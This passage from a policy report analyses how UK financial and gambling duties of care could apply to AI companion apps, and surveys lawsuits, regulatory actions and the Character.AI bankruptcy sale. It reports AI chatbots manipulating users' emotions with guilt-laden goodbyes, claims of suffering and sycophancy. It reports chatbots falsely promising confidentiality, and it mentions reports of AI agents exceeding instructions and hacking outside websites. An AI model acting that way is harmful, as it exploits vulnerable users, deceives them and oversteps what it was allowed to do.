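Good faith means honesty, fair and open dealing, and meeting customers' reasonable expectations. The FCA's examples of bad faith include manipulating customers' emotions or biases to mislead them or create demand for a product. Another example is taking advantage of a customer's vulnerability in a way that is likely to cause detriment. Practice (b), offering a paid upgrade when the user is distressed, would be hard to defend against either charge.

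Under the FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty*, harm is foreseeable if a prudent firm acting reasonably would have expected it. Firms can't excuse themselves by choosing not to look, because the FCA expects them to collect enough information to avoid such harm. One of its examples of such harm is a customer who can't cancel an unsuitable product because the process is unclear or difficult. Firms must also consider what happens when they change or withdraw a product, and may need to give customers time and support to find an alternative. The FCA sometimes wants firms to slow customers down, for example by requiring them to watch a video about the risks before they can buy a complex, risky investment.

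Under the Duty, firms may pursue profit and do not have to put a customer's interests before their own in the way a trustee must. They are also not responsible for risks inherent in a product, such as the risk of repossession with a mortgage, if they reasonably believe that the customer understood and accepted them.

For companion apps, the main advantage of a duty of care over unfair-practice law is that a regulator would not have to identify a transactional decision or imagine an average consumer. The FCA applies the obligations to each interaction when a financial firm deals with customers individually, and a companion app deals with its users that way all day.

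The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* also requires firms to track what customers experience from their products, so they can see whether they are meeting the other obligations. If one group does worse than another with the same product, the FCA expects the firm to act.

### Markers of harm in gambling

The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling companies in Great Britain, gives more detailed instructions. Its main rule on customers at risk, *3.4.3*, is a condition of most online licences. From the moment a customer opens an account, companies must monitor at least seven kinds of indicator: how much the customer spends, patterns in that spending, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour, what the customer tells the company, use of tools such as deposit limits, and signs from the account.

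The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) gives examples of each. Customers may chase their losses, play for longer and longer, complain angrily, or set limits so high that they are meaningless. Gambling overnight is another warning sign, since the customers at highest risk are much more likely to do it.

The Commission defines vulnerability in almost the same words as the FCA and also lists bereavement. It expects operators to act on the information they have, not to screen every customer for every possible difficulty. In one of its scenarios, a customer uses the operator's chat function to discuss a recent bereavement and how it is affecting their gambling. The operator should review the account for other signs of harm, monitor it closely and make sure suitable limits are in place. If the concerns are significant, it should close the account.

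One of the Commission's lessons from past cases closely resembles practice (b). A customer mentioned a recent bereavement and said they were struggling with their gambling, but the operator ignored this and kept offering bonuses.

Once an operator identifies a risk, its response must match the number and seriousness of the signs. The operator can start with a message about limits and work up to closing the account, but it must go straight to strong action if the situation calls for it. When the signs are strong, it must stop direct marketing and new bonuses. Software must trigger action in these cases, staff must review each one, and the customer must be able to contest the decision.

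Operators must then check whether the customer's behaviour changed, and evaluate their whole approach, for example through trials. One weakness is that each operator defines for itself what counts as a strong sign. The Commission partly compensates by requiring operators to compare the number of customers they contact with the published rate of problem gambling, so a company that contacts almost nobody will find it hard to claim that its thresholds are reasonable.

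Customers can also restrict their own gambling. Since October 2025, operators have had to prompt new customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit. People can use GAMSTOP, a free national scheme, to exclude themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months or longer. The government has also capped stakes on online slot games at £5 a spin, or £2 for players aged 18 to 24. These caps apply automatically, so they protect people even if the operator knows nothing about their troubles.

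### What breaches have cost

The Gambling Commission can fine operators and suspend or revoke their licences. In March 2023, three businesses in the William Hill group agreed to pay £19.2 million for failures in protecting customers and preventing money laundering. One new customer had spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. The group had also let 331 people gamble on one of its brands after they had excluded themselves from another. In August 2022, Entain, the owner of Ladbrokes, agreed to pay £17 million for similar failures. One of its customers had often gambled through the night and deposited about £231,000 over 18 months, and the company's only intervention was one online chat. Both cases concerned earlier versions of the rules, but the companies had the kind of information that the current indicators cover and did too little with it.

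The FCA's most relevant fine was also for conduct that predated its current rules. In May 2024, it fined HSBC £6.3 million for failing to consider the circumstances of customers who had fallen behind on payments. The bank had already paid about £185 million in redress to some 1.5 million customers, nearly 30 times the fine. A company that builds a harmful practice into a mass-market product may therefore have to pay more in redress than in fines.

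Enforcement of the Consumer Duty is at an early stage. The FCA's July newsletter, *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026), lists 11 open investigations into possible breaches and no completed cases. Most of the FCA's pressure is less formal. It intervened with firms 382 times in the last financial year, though not always over the Duty. After reviewing how insurers valued vehicles, it expected about 270,000 motorists to receive a total of £200 million.

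The intervention closest to the example app involved a platform for contracts for difference, which are high-risk bets on price movements. Two unauthorised firms were sending customers to the platform after selling them training and software that gave a false sense of the likely returns. The FCA was concerned that the platform was exploiting customers' biases to create demand, and the platform stopped accepting customers from the two firms. Supervisors raised this concern, and it was not a finding from a contested case, but the intervention shows that a regulator enforcing a general duty can object to how a company creates demand and get the company to change without a trial.

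### Have these duties reduced harm?

In 2024 the FCA began evaluating how firms treat vulnerable customers, and it published the results in March 2025 as *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*. The FCA analysed survey responses from 725 firms, examined how 29 firms monitored outcomes, and asked seven banks and building societies how they handled bereavement and powers of attorney. It also commissioned research that included a survey of 1,500 consumers. The Duty had led firms to pay more attention to vulnerable customers, but these customers still reported worse outcomes than others. The FCA's researchers found that people with several characteristics of vulnerability were particularly likely to report worse outcomes.

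Financial firms were better at taking steps to help vulnerable customers than at checking whether those steps worked. In the FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025), 88% of surveyed firms reported full or strong action to train their staff, though the survey was voluntary and self-assessed. When the FCA examined monitoring directly, most firms could not show that they tracked vulnerable customers' outcomes effectively and acted on the results. Many measured things that were easy to count, such as call times, training records and how long it took to transfer a dead customer's money. Only 36% of surveyed firms said they frequently used data on customers' behaviour.

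Firms often do not know who needs help. Only four in ten vulnerable customers said they had told their provider about their needs, according to the law firm CMS's *FCA* (2025), and 58% of those said the firm had acted to support them. Fewer than one in four vulnerable customers therefore reported both disclosing a need and receiving support, though some of the others may not have needed any. When firms did know about a customer's circumstances, most customers had a positive outcome, according to the FCA's research. Companion apps have an advantage here because many of their users disclose such circumstances unprompted.

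But firms that know about a problem don't always act on it. *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* (Tuahene, 2026) reports that when the FCA asked firms in a later review how they adapted products for vulnerable customers, many described how they identified them instead. In July 2026, the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* that some firms still had not clearly defined good and poor outcomes. In its casework, the Gambling Commission has also found operators that correctly identified harm but responded so slowly that it got worse.

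None of the FCA's work isolates the effect of the Duty, because there is no comparison group of firms without it. The share of adults with a characteristic of vulnerability fell from 52% to 49% between 2022 and 2024, but that figure mostly measures people's circumstances, not how firms treat them. A change in how the FCA weighted its survey may also explain part of the fall.

Gambling researchers have run better experiments, but they tested individual tools rather than the whole system. The Gambling Commission cites a 2015 study by Auer and Griffiths of pop-up messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games. A message with personal feedback raised the share of players who stopped from 0.67% to 1.39%. In 2019, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring published a randomised trial with 4,328 online slot players. Prompting people to set a deposit limit made no detectable difference to how much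 they lost.

Tools that depend on the customer's choice therefore seem to do little on their own. These trials provide less evidence about compulsory measures, such as stopping bonuses or capping stakes, which don't require the customer to resist anything. Relying mainly on reminders to take a break would be a mistake for companion apps.

### The duty applied to the example app

Some obligations would apply to every user, even if the company had seen no sign of trouble. Practices (a) and (c), the guilt-laden goodbye and the claim to suffer when left alone, use people's emotions to keep them attached to a product. A company acting in good faith would remove both. It could not plausibly call them necessary, since Flourish works without manipulative goodbyes. It might argue that a subscriber who chats for longer is not creating "demand" in the FCA's sense. The duty to avoid foreseeable harm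 would be a better basis for action if the company's own records showed that these messages kept people from leaving when they wanted to.

For practice (d), moving a familiar personality behind a higher price, the duty would govern how the company manages the change. The company would have to work out in advance who was likely to be distressed and how badly. Reasonable steps might include giving several months' notice and letting existing subscribers keep the personality at the old price for a time. Luka did something similar when it restored the old Replika personalities for existing users, but only after the distress had occurred. The FCA's idea of helping customers find an alternative is less useful here because no competitor sells the same character.

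The company would need markers of harm for individual users. Spending and time are the obvious ones, but a user on a flat $70 subscription may never spend more, and Character.AI users average 75 minutes a day, so a low time threshold would flag ordinary users. Time also may not be the best guide to harm. In the trial that blocked people from AI assistants, the heaviest users did not gain the most.

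Better markers would show that someone is losing control or giving up other things. Examples are repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app, removing a limit soon after setting it, using the app through the night, buying more after each distressed conversation, and telling the character that they want to stop and can't. Following the gambling guidance, the company would look for combinations of these. Bereavement alone would be a reason to stop targeted offers and watch for other signs, but it would not be evidence of dependence, since someone who talks to an app every night after a funeral may just be grieving.

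The response could follow the Gambling Commission's five levels. The right-hand column shows one way to adapt them.

| Strength of response | Examples in gambling | Possible version for the example app |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Messages about limits; information on spending or behaviour | A weekly summary of time and spending, with an offer to set a limit |
| Medium | A phone call; details of support services; less direct marketing | A message from the company, outside the conversation, with details of bereavement support |
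| Medium-strong | Requiring the customer to set a spending limit; showing fewer products | Requiring a spending limit; hiding virtual gifts and relationship scores |
| Strong | No direct marketing or new bonuses; limits or a time-out set by the operator | No offers at all; a cap on purchases; no unprompted messages |
| Very strong | Closing the account | Taking no more money and winding down use gradually, with help from a person |

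The company should speak in its own name when it intervenes. A character that expresses concern about how much the user talks to it would still be using the user's attachment, even if for a better purpose, and the user might hear it as rejection. The Commission advises that messages that help customers think about their own behaviour can work better than messages that seem to nag, and this advice would carry over well.

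Sales messages would need separate checks, because practice (b) can arise unintentionally if software learns that distressed people buy. The Commission draws a workable distinction for bonuses, under which features that apply to all customers are unlikely to count as a bonus but offers aimed at individuals probably do. By analogy, the example app could keep a standard "upgrade" button in its menu but could not show someone an offer because they had written that they were distressed. Before releasing any sales system, the company should test it on simulated conversations with grieving users. After release, it should compare purchases made after distressed messages with purchases at other times, including how often each leads to a refund request.

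The company would have to measure outcomes. Counting the support messages the app displayed would repeat the mistake the FCA found in banks, which counted training records instead. The renewal rate would be a worse measure, because it counts a dependent user who can't leave the same as a satisfied one. More useful measures would be whether users who try to cut back succeed, whether users regret their purchases, and whether they see other people less after several months. The company should compare bereaved users with others on each measure, but it could do so only for those who had disclosed a bereavement or agreed to answer questions.

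The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* gives examples of good practice that a small app company could copy. One firm combined customer feedback, complaints, performance data and testing. A smaller firm used its past performance and available benchmarks to set thresholds for action. A software company can run experiments more easily than a bank. For example, it could give half its users plain goodbyes and check whether they were better off than the other half three months later.

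Finally, the company would keep records that a regulator could inspect. These should include its definitions of the markers, the actions it took and their results, the triggers for its offers, and its tests of different messages. Under the laws discussed earlier, the outcome often depends on such internal evidence. Most of these records would concern design decisions and group results, so a regulator would seldom need to read anyone's conversations. The monitoring would still intrude on users' privacy, since the company would have to analyse intimate messages to find some of the markers.

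### Where the comparison fails

Neither regime covers companion apps today. The FCA applies the Consumer Duty only to business within its regulatory remit, which doesn't include selling conversation. The Gambling Commission's rule binds only companies with a gambling licence. Even an app that sold random virtual gifts would not normally need a licence, because British law counts this as gambling only if the prize is money or something worth money, and users usually can't exchange virtual gifts, such as an outfit for a character, for cash.

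The Duty covers a bank's chatbot because the FCA treats product design and customer support as part of a firm's regulated business. One of the FCA's examples of bad faith is using AI in a product in ways that could harm consumers. A bank could therefore breach the Duty if its assistant pushed a loan at a customer who had just mentioned a funeral, but a companion app would not be in breach if it sold the same person a voice call. The FCA may soon act against financial firms' use of AI more generally. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings after the regulator detected failings at more than 200 companies.

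Licensing also helps regulators enforce a duty of care. The FCA and the Gambling Commission know which companies they supervise, can demand information from them, and can stop them from trading. Nobody needs permission to launch a companion app, and hundreds exist, some from small developers who could close one app and open another. Lawmakers could create a duty without requiring licences, as some proposals for AI would, but the regulator would have to find the companies first. In practice, such a duty would probably constrain large, established companies much more than the rest.

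Both regimes also rely heavily on money as a measure. Gambling harm usually leaves a trail of deposits, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to support customers' financial objectives. The harm from a companion app may be that someone lets a friendship lapse, which financial records would not show. There is also no published rate of problematic companion app use, as there is for gambling, so a regulator could not easily tell whether a company was contacting too few users. Companies could partly address this by asking users what they want from the app when they join, and again later. Someone who signed up to get through a few bad months and still talks to the character for three hours a night two years later might welcome the question.

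The hardest difference is that users often want the attachment. Gamblers don't usually want to lose money, but many people install a companion app to form a close relationship, even if it is with an AI. A company would argue that dependence is an inherent risk that users accept, like the risk of repossession that comes with a mortgage. This argument has some force for ordinary attachment, but much less for dependence that the company has deliberately deepened. Under the FCA's rules, whether a firm can reasonably believe that customers accept a risk depends partly on how it designed the product and what it told them, and few people who install an app know that the company has tested which farewell messages best keep users from leaving.

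This difference also affects the strongest remedy, which is closing the customer's account. A gambling customer whose account is closed may be angry, but they lose access to a harmful activity and usually keep money they would otherwise have lost. Closing a companion app account takes away something the user may experience as a partner, and the most dependent users would suffer most. The reaction to Replika's changes in 2023 shows how badly users can take such a loss. A duty of care for companion apps would therefore need a different last resort. The company could immediately stop charging the user and selling to them, but it should end the relationship slowly, if at all.

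## What have regulators and courts done about these products so far?

The British duties of care don't cover companion apps, so authorities and families have used other laws. They have acted many times since 2023, mostly to protect children and personal data. None of the decisions described below establishes that exploiting an adult's emotional dependence is itself unlawful. Much of the record consists of allegations that no court has tested, and the best-known private case ended in a settlement.

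### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On February 2, 2023, it ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. It based the order on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Replika asked new users for only a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block people who told it they were children. The Garante reasoned that Luka could not rely on a contract with a child as its legal basis for using the child's data. It added that a product meant to influence people's moods could increase the risks to anyone still growing up or emotionally fragile.

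The remark about fragility also covers adults, but it mainly explained why the Garante considered the matter urgent. The breaches it later established were about data. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that in February 2023 the company had identified no proper legal basis for its data processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka had since introduced age checks, but the Garante found them deficient and ordered the company to improve them. The Garante also opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained the model behind the app.

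A public authority made these findings, so they are more firmly established than almost anything else in the record. But none of them depends on how a character treated its user. If the example app had a sound privacy policy and good age checks, it could comply with every part of the Italian decision and still use all four of its practices on adults.

### Complaints and inquiries at the FTC

The action closest to the example app is a complaint about Replika that three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, sent to the FTC in January 2025. They alleged that Replika's maker, Luka, had advertised with testimonials from people who did not exist and had misrepresented research on the app's benefits. They also criticized the app's design, alleging that characters sent intimate messages early on to get users attached and that the app promoted paid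 upgrades at emotionally or sexually charged moments.

The allegations about advertising fit the law on deception easily, because whether a testimonial is real is a question of fact. The allegation about upgrades closely resembles practice (b), offering a paid upgrade when the user is distressed, and it would be just as hard to show injury or a misleading claim. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency doesn't have to respond. No FTC case against Luka is known to have followed.

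In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, to the Department of Justice, alleging that its chatbot, My AI, posed risks and harm to young users. The FTC published no details of the alleged harm. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became chairman days later, opposed the referral.

In September 2025, the FTC under Ferguson ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The questions covered how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with information from conversations. The answers could contain the kind of internal evidence that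 an unfairness case would need.

But the study concentrates on children and teenagers, and Luka was not among the seven recipients. Only one of them, Character Technologies, had a companion app as its main product. A study of how companies profit from lonely adults would have covered a different set of companies.

A year later, the FTC confirmed a second, wider investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) connects it with recent disclosures that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), an agency official described the investigation as an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive acts, but neither of the news reports that Bot Mutiny summarises identified the conduct being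 examined. Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reports that the FTC sent subpoenas to both companies in October. The investigation might come to cover emotional dependence, but there is no public sign that it has so far.

### State lawsuits and investigations

State attorneys general have been more willing to sue. Kentucky sued Character Technologies on January 8, 2026, in the first state suit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman alleged that the chatbot "preys upon children’s inability to distinguish between real and artificial ‘friends’", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). The suit relies on the state's Consumer Protection Act and Consumer Data Protection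 Act, among other laws. According to LegalReader, Kentucky is seeking at least $2,000 per violation and an order against further unfair or deceptive conduct.

According to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*, Kentucky accuses the company of deploying technology that "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions" and then manipulates them. This allegation isn't limited to children, so if a court found the practice unfair, the reasoning could also apply to a bereaved adult. The claim remains an allegation, as do the conversations encouraging self-harm that Kentucky made public when it released the full complaint in October 2026. In response to the suit, Character.AI pointed out that it had already stopped American users under 18 from having open-ended chats.

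Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened investigations of Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio in August 2025. PPC Land reports that he was examining possible breaches of privacy law and whether the companies misled children by presenting chatbots as mental health services. Two months earlier, advocacy groups led by the Consumer Federation of America had complained to the FTC and state authorities about "therapist" characters. A false claim to be a licensed therapist is easier to challenge than a false claim to be a friend, because a licence can be checked and states already regulate who may call themselves a therapist.

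Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state filed a consumer protection case with ten counts and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). It accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. In September, a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

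Two weeks after that report, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by third parties, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Both requests go far beyond changing a harmful feature. A judge could agree that OpenAI misled consumers and still doubt that consumer law allows a court to supervise how the company builds its models. The case will therefore test how broad a remedy these laws allow, but probably not whether they cover attachment.

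Attorneys general have also applied pressure without suing. In December 2025, 42 of them sent a letter urging more than a dozen companies to add safeguards against sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and output that encourages delusions. The letter had no legal force, but it was one of the few official actions to address vulnerable people of any age. It also addressed sycophancy, the design hardest to challenge under unfair-practice law.

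California and Delaware had stronger leverage over OpenAI, because their attorneys general oversee charities and the company's nonprofit parent needed to restructure. In September 2025, the attorneys general reminded its board that the restructuring plan was "subject to review" and pressed it on children's safety, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Later that month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the company's response encouraged him (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). Few makers of companion apps have a nonprofit parent, so this method would be hard to repeat.

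States can act much faster when the wrong is already well defined. In January 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sent xAI a cease and desist letter the same week he announced an investigation (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The letter concerned nonconsensual sexual images and child abuse material, which California law already prohibits. No state has an equally clear rule against making users dependent on a product.

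### Lawsuits by families and users

In the leading private case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations on Character.AI. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to present themselves as real people, including a licensed therapist and an adult lover, and that her son had become dependent on them. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn and breach of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

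Character.AI's main defence was that the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protects its users' right to receive what its chatbots write. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product to the extent that the harm came from its design rather than from ideas the characters expressed. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case continue, including the consumer law claim.

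Conway's ruling on speech matters beyond product liability because practices (a) and (c), the guilt-laden goodbye and the claim to suffer when left alone, consist entirely of words, as does any sales pitch by a character. If courts protected those words as they protect a novel's, American authorities would find it hard to restrict them unless they were misleading commercial claims. The ruling leaves room for regulation, but it was an early decision by a trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. It does not bind other courts, and it doesn't establish that the design was defective or caused the death.

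In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will judge the evidence. The amount is undisclosed, according to Harrison Dupré's *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (2026). The settlement may have been right for the families, but it left other users without a ruling on how far a company may go to deepen their attachment.

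Matthew and Maria Raine filed a similar case about a general assistant, Raine v. OpenAI, in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. They alleged that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide. They blamed design choices that they said were meant to create dependence, such as stored memories, displays of empathy and constant validation. They sued for product liability and negligence, and also under California's Unfair Competition Law.

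OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use, which prohibit discussing self-harm with the product in the way he did, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The terms-of-use argument is the weaker answer to a consumer claim, since a rule buried in the terms does little to protect the people who most need it. The argument that ChatGPT directed him to help concerns causation, which is likely to be the hardest issue in any such case.

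Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. They are more relevant to adults because six of the seven users were adults, the oldest aged 48. Four suits concerned deaths by suicide, and three concerned people who survived severe psychological harm. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. They brought claims under negligence, product liability and consumer law. If these claims reach judgment, courts will have to decide whether it is reasonable to expect adults to resist a sycophantic product.

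### Authorities outside the United States

Consumer authorities elsewhere have done less, and most foreign cases rest on privacy or online safety law. In October 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary notice against Snap, alleging that it had not properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, particularly to children. The office closed the case in May 2024 after Snap carried out a better assessment. In early 2026 Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, was investigating whether Novi's AI companion service had age checks strong enough to keep children away from pornography.

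In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to four companion app companies, including Character Technologies and the makers of Nomi and Chai. The companies had to explain how they protected children from sexual content and from conversations encouraging self-harm. In August 2025, Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas. Both actions were about children, and the Australian notices were demands for information, not findings against the companies.

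The best example of a consumer authority acting against a chatbot is an Italian case that did not concern companionship. In June 2025, Italy's competition and consumer authority, which had also brought the Compass Banca case, opened an investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It suspected that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information, which would be a misleading practice under Italy's version of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, and the authority accepted those commitments without finding an infringement.

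That case was small, but it is somewhat relevant to companion app makers because it shows that a European consumer authority will examine what users need to know about how a chatbot works, without waiting for a law about AI. The same authority could ask whether an app misleads users by claiming to suffer when left alone.

### What happened to Character.AI's users

Character.AI's bankruptcy raised the question of what a failing company may do with the conversations of people who confided in it, which none of the lawsuits had addressed. According to a court filing by the US Trustee, the part of the Department of Justice that oversees bankruptcies, the company still had 12 million monthly users in October 2026, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform. Its chat histories were valuable because people had trusted it, and its creditors had an interest in getting the best price for those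 histories.

The company's promises about those chats were unclear. It told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The policy also allowed the company to transfer personal data if the business was sold. The Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on July 1, when it was already looking for a buyer, according to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

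The chatbots' own statements had been much clearer. One told users who asked that it was "a safe, confidential space" and would not share anything without their permission. Another, playing a therapist in a test by two consumer groups, promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

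The difference between the policy and the chatbots' promises matters legally because US bankruptcy law's special protection for customers' data is designed for written policies, not for statements that a model makes up in conversation. The protection applies mainly if the company had a policy against transferring the data. In that case, the company can't depart from the policy unless an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise and the court approves the sale. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted a transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

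Consumer law takes a broader view of what a company has told its customers. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failing online toy shop, for trying to sell customer information that it had promised never to share. Character.AI's written promise was weaker than Toysmart's, but a user who asks the product whether a chat is private and gets a clear answer has little reason to check the small print. The company could reply that its characters are fictional, though no court has ruled on the point. That defence is reasonable when a pirate character promises to keep a secret, but much less so when a chatbot answers a sincere question about the service.

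At a hearing on October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. He later ordered the appointment at the urging of a coalition of states, and the Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, Nguyen's (2026) announcement for Oregon's attorney general.

In mid-November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that was one day old, as the opening bidder for its app, models, brand and user data, at $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract that required a court order letting the data move without anyone's consent and protecting the buyer from liability for past conversations. Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made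 no promises about privacy or safety after that.

On November 23, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. The sale would cover more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, each linked to the user's profile and IP address. It also included Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged, which would be especially useful to anyone looking for vulnerable people.

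The states had four main objections to the terms, according to the Illinois Attorney General:

- The buyer could ignore the privacy rules that users had signed up to, and refuse anyone who wanted their chats erased.
- It could pass the chats to another owner without telling users or the court.
- Its contract named no parent company or investors.
- Character.AI had told bidders things about its safety failures that it had not told the court or its users.

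They added that the chatbot service itself "appears to violate" their laws on unfair and deceptive practices, a question the bankruptcy court did not need to decide. At a minimum, they wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and to include conditions protecting users.

The judge approved the bidder the next day, on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's technology. The Disney deal does not include users' chats.

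Character.ai denied in its statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it was selling data to a data buyer. The new owner would continue to run the app, and users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The new owner would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Both deals still need the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

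The states therefore appear to have won much of what they wanted for children, although a child who registered with a false date of birth may still be treated as an adult. Adults have fewer assurances. The buyer says it is committed to Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but the announcement gives no specific limits on using adults' chats to train models, target advertisements or decide whom to offer an upgrade.

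Blocking the transfer altogether would have hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. An adult who has talked to the same character for two years may fear losing it more than they fear a new owner, and without the chat history the character would not be the same. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that sellers should at least have to get customers to opt in before handing over their data. This would respect both the users who want to keep their companion and those who don't trust the new owner, but only if the choice were fair. If the new owner could make people accept any use of their chats or lose the companion, it would be exploiting their attachment much as practice (d) does, in this case to get their data. A better condition would let users keep the character while refusing every use of their conversations that isn't needed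 to run the service.

### Many consumer claims, no ruling on adult dependence

The table lists the nine main actions. It leaves out letters and investigations about which little is public, and the seven later suits against OpenAI.

| Action | Main legal basis | People mainly concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's case against Luka | Data protection | Children | Findings and a €5 million fine |
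| Advocacy groups' complaint about Replika | Consumer law | Adults | No known FTC case |
| FTC orders to seven companies | Consumer law | Children and teenagers | Study, with no accusations |
| FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Consumer law | Consumers in general | Open investigation |
| Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies | Consumer law, with data protection | Children | Allegations |
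| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Consumer law | Young people | Allegations |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Product liability and negligence | A 14-year-old | Early ruling, then settlement |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Product liability and negligence | A 16-year-old | Allegations, which OpenAI denies |
| States' objection to the Character.AI sale | Bankruptcy, privacy and consumer law | Users of all ages | Children's accounts excluded; court approval pending |

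Five of the nine cases rest mainly on consumer law, two on product liability, one on data protection and one on a mixture. The two product liability cases, brought by Garcia and the Raines, also include consumer claims, so Italy's privacy case is the only one without a consumer law argument. It is also the only one that has ended in a finding against a company. People bringing cases favor consumer law because its terms are broad and states can enforce it without new legislation. No consumer law decision has yet established which companion app designs are illegal.

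Six of the nine mainly concern minors, partly because the worst reported harm has happened to teenagers and partly because age makes a case simpler. An authority can prove age from a birth certificate, a company can't easily argue that a 14-year-old accepted the risk, and the remedy is often to keep children out. But excluding children lets a company leave the product unchanged for everyone else. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, but that change didn't require it to alter how its characters said goodbye to lonely adults.

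None of these actions has led to a ruling that exploiting an adult's emotional dependence is itself unlawful. The complaint about Replika raised the issue most directly, but no authority is known to have decided it. The November 2025 suits against OpenAI are more likely to produce a judgment about adults, but they concern suicide and severe psychological breakdown, and a court could decide them on the failure to respond to a crisis without considering dependence. A court would less readily recognise any harm to the example app's user, who is lonely, pays $70 a year and would find it painful to leave.

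## What do the laws written for AI systems and chatbots add?

For adults, these laws mostly add a notice that the chatbot is not human and a procedure for users who mention suicide. The clearest American bans on emotional manipulation protect only minors. The EU's ban covers adults but applies only when significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely. China's regulators have come closest to treating dependence as a problem in itself.

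### The EU's ban on manipulation

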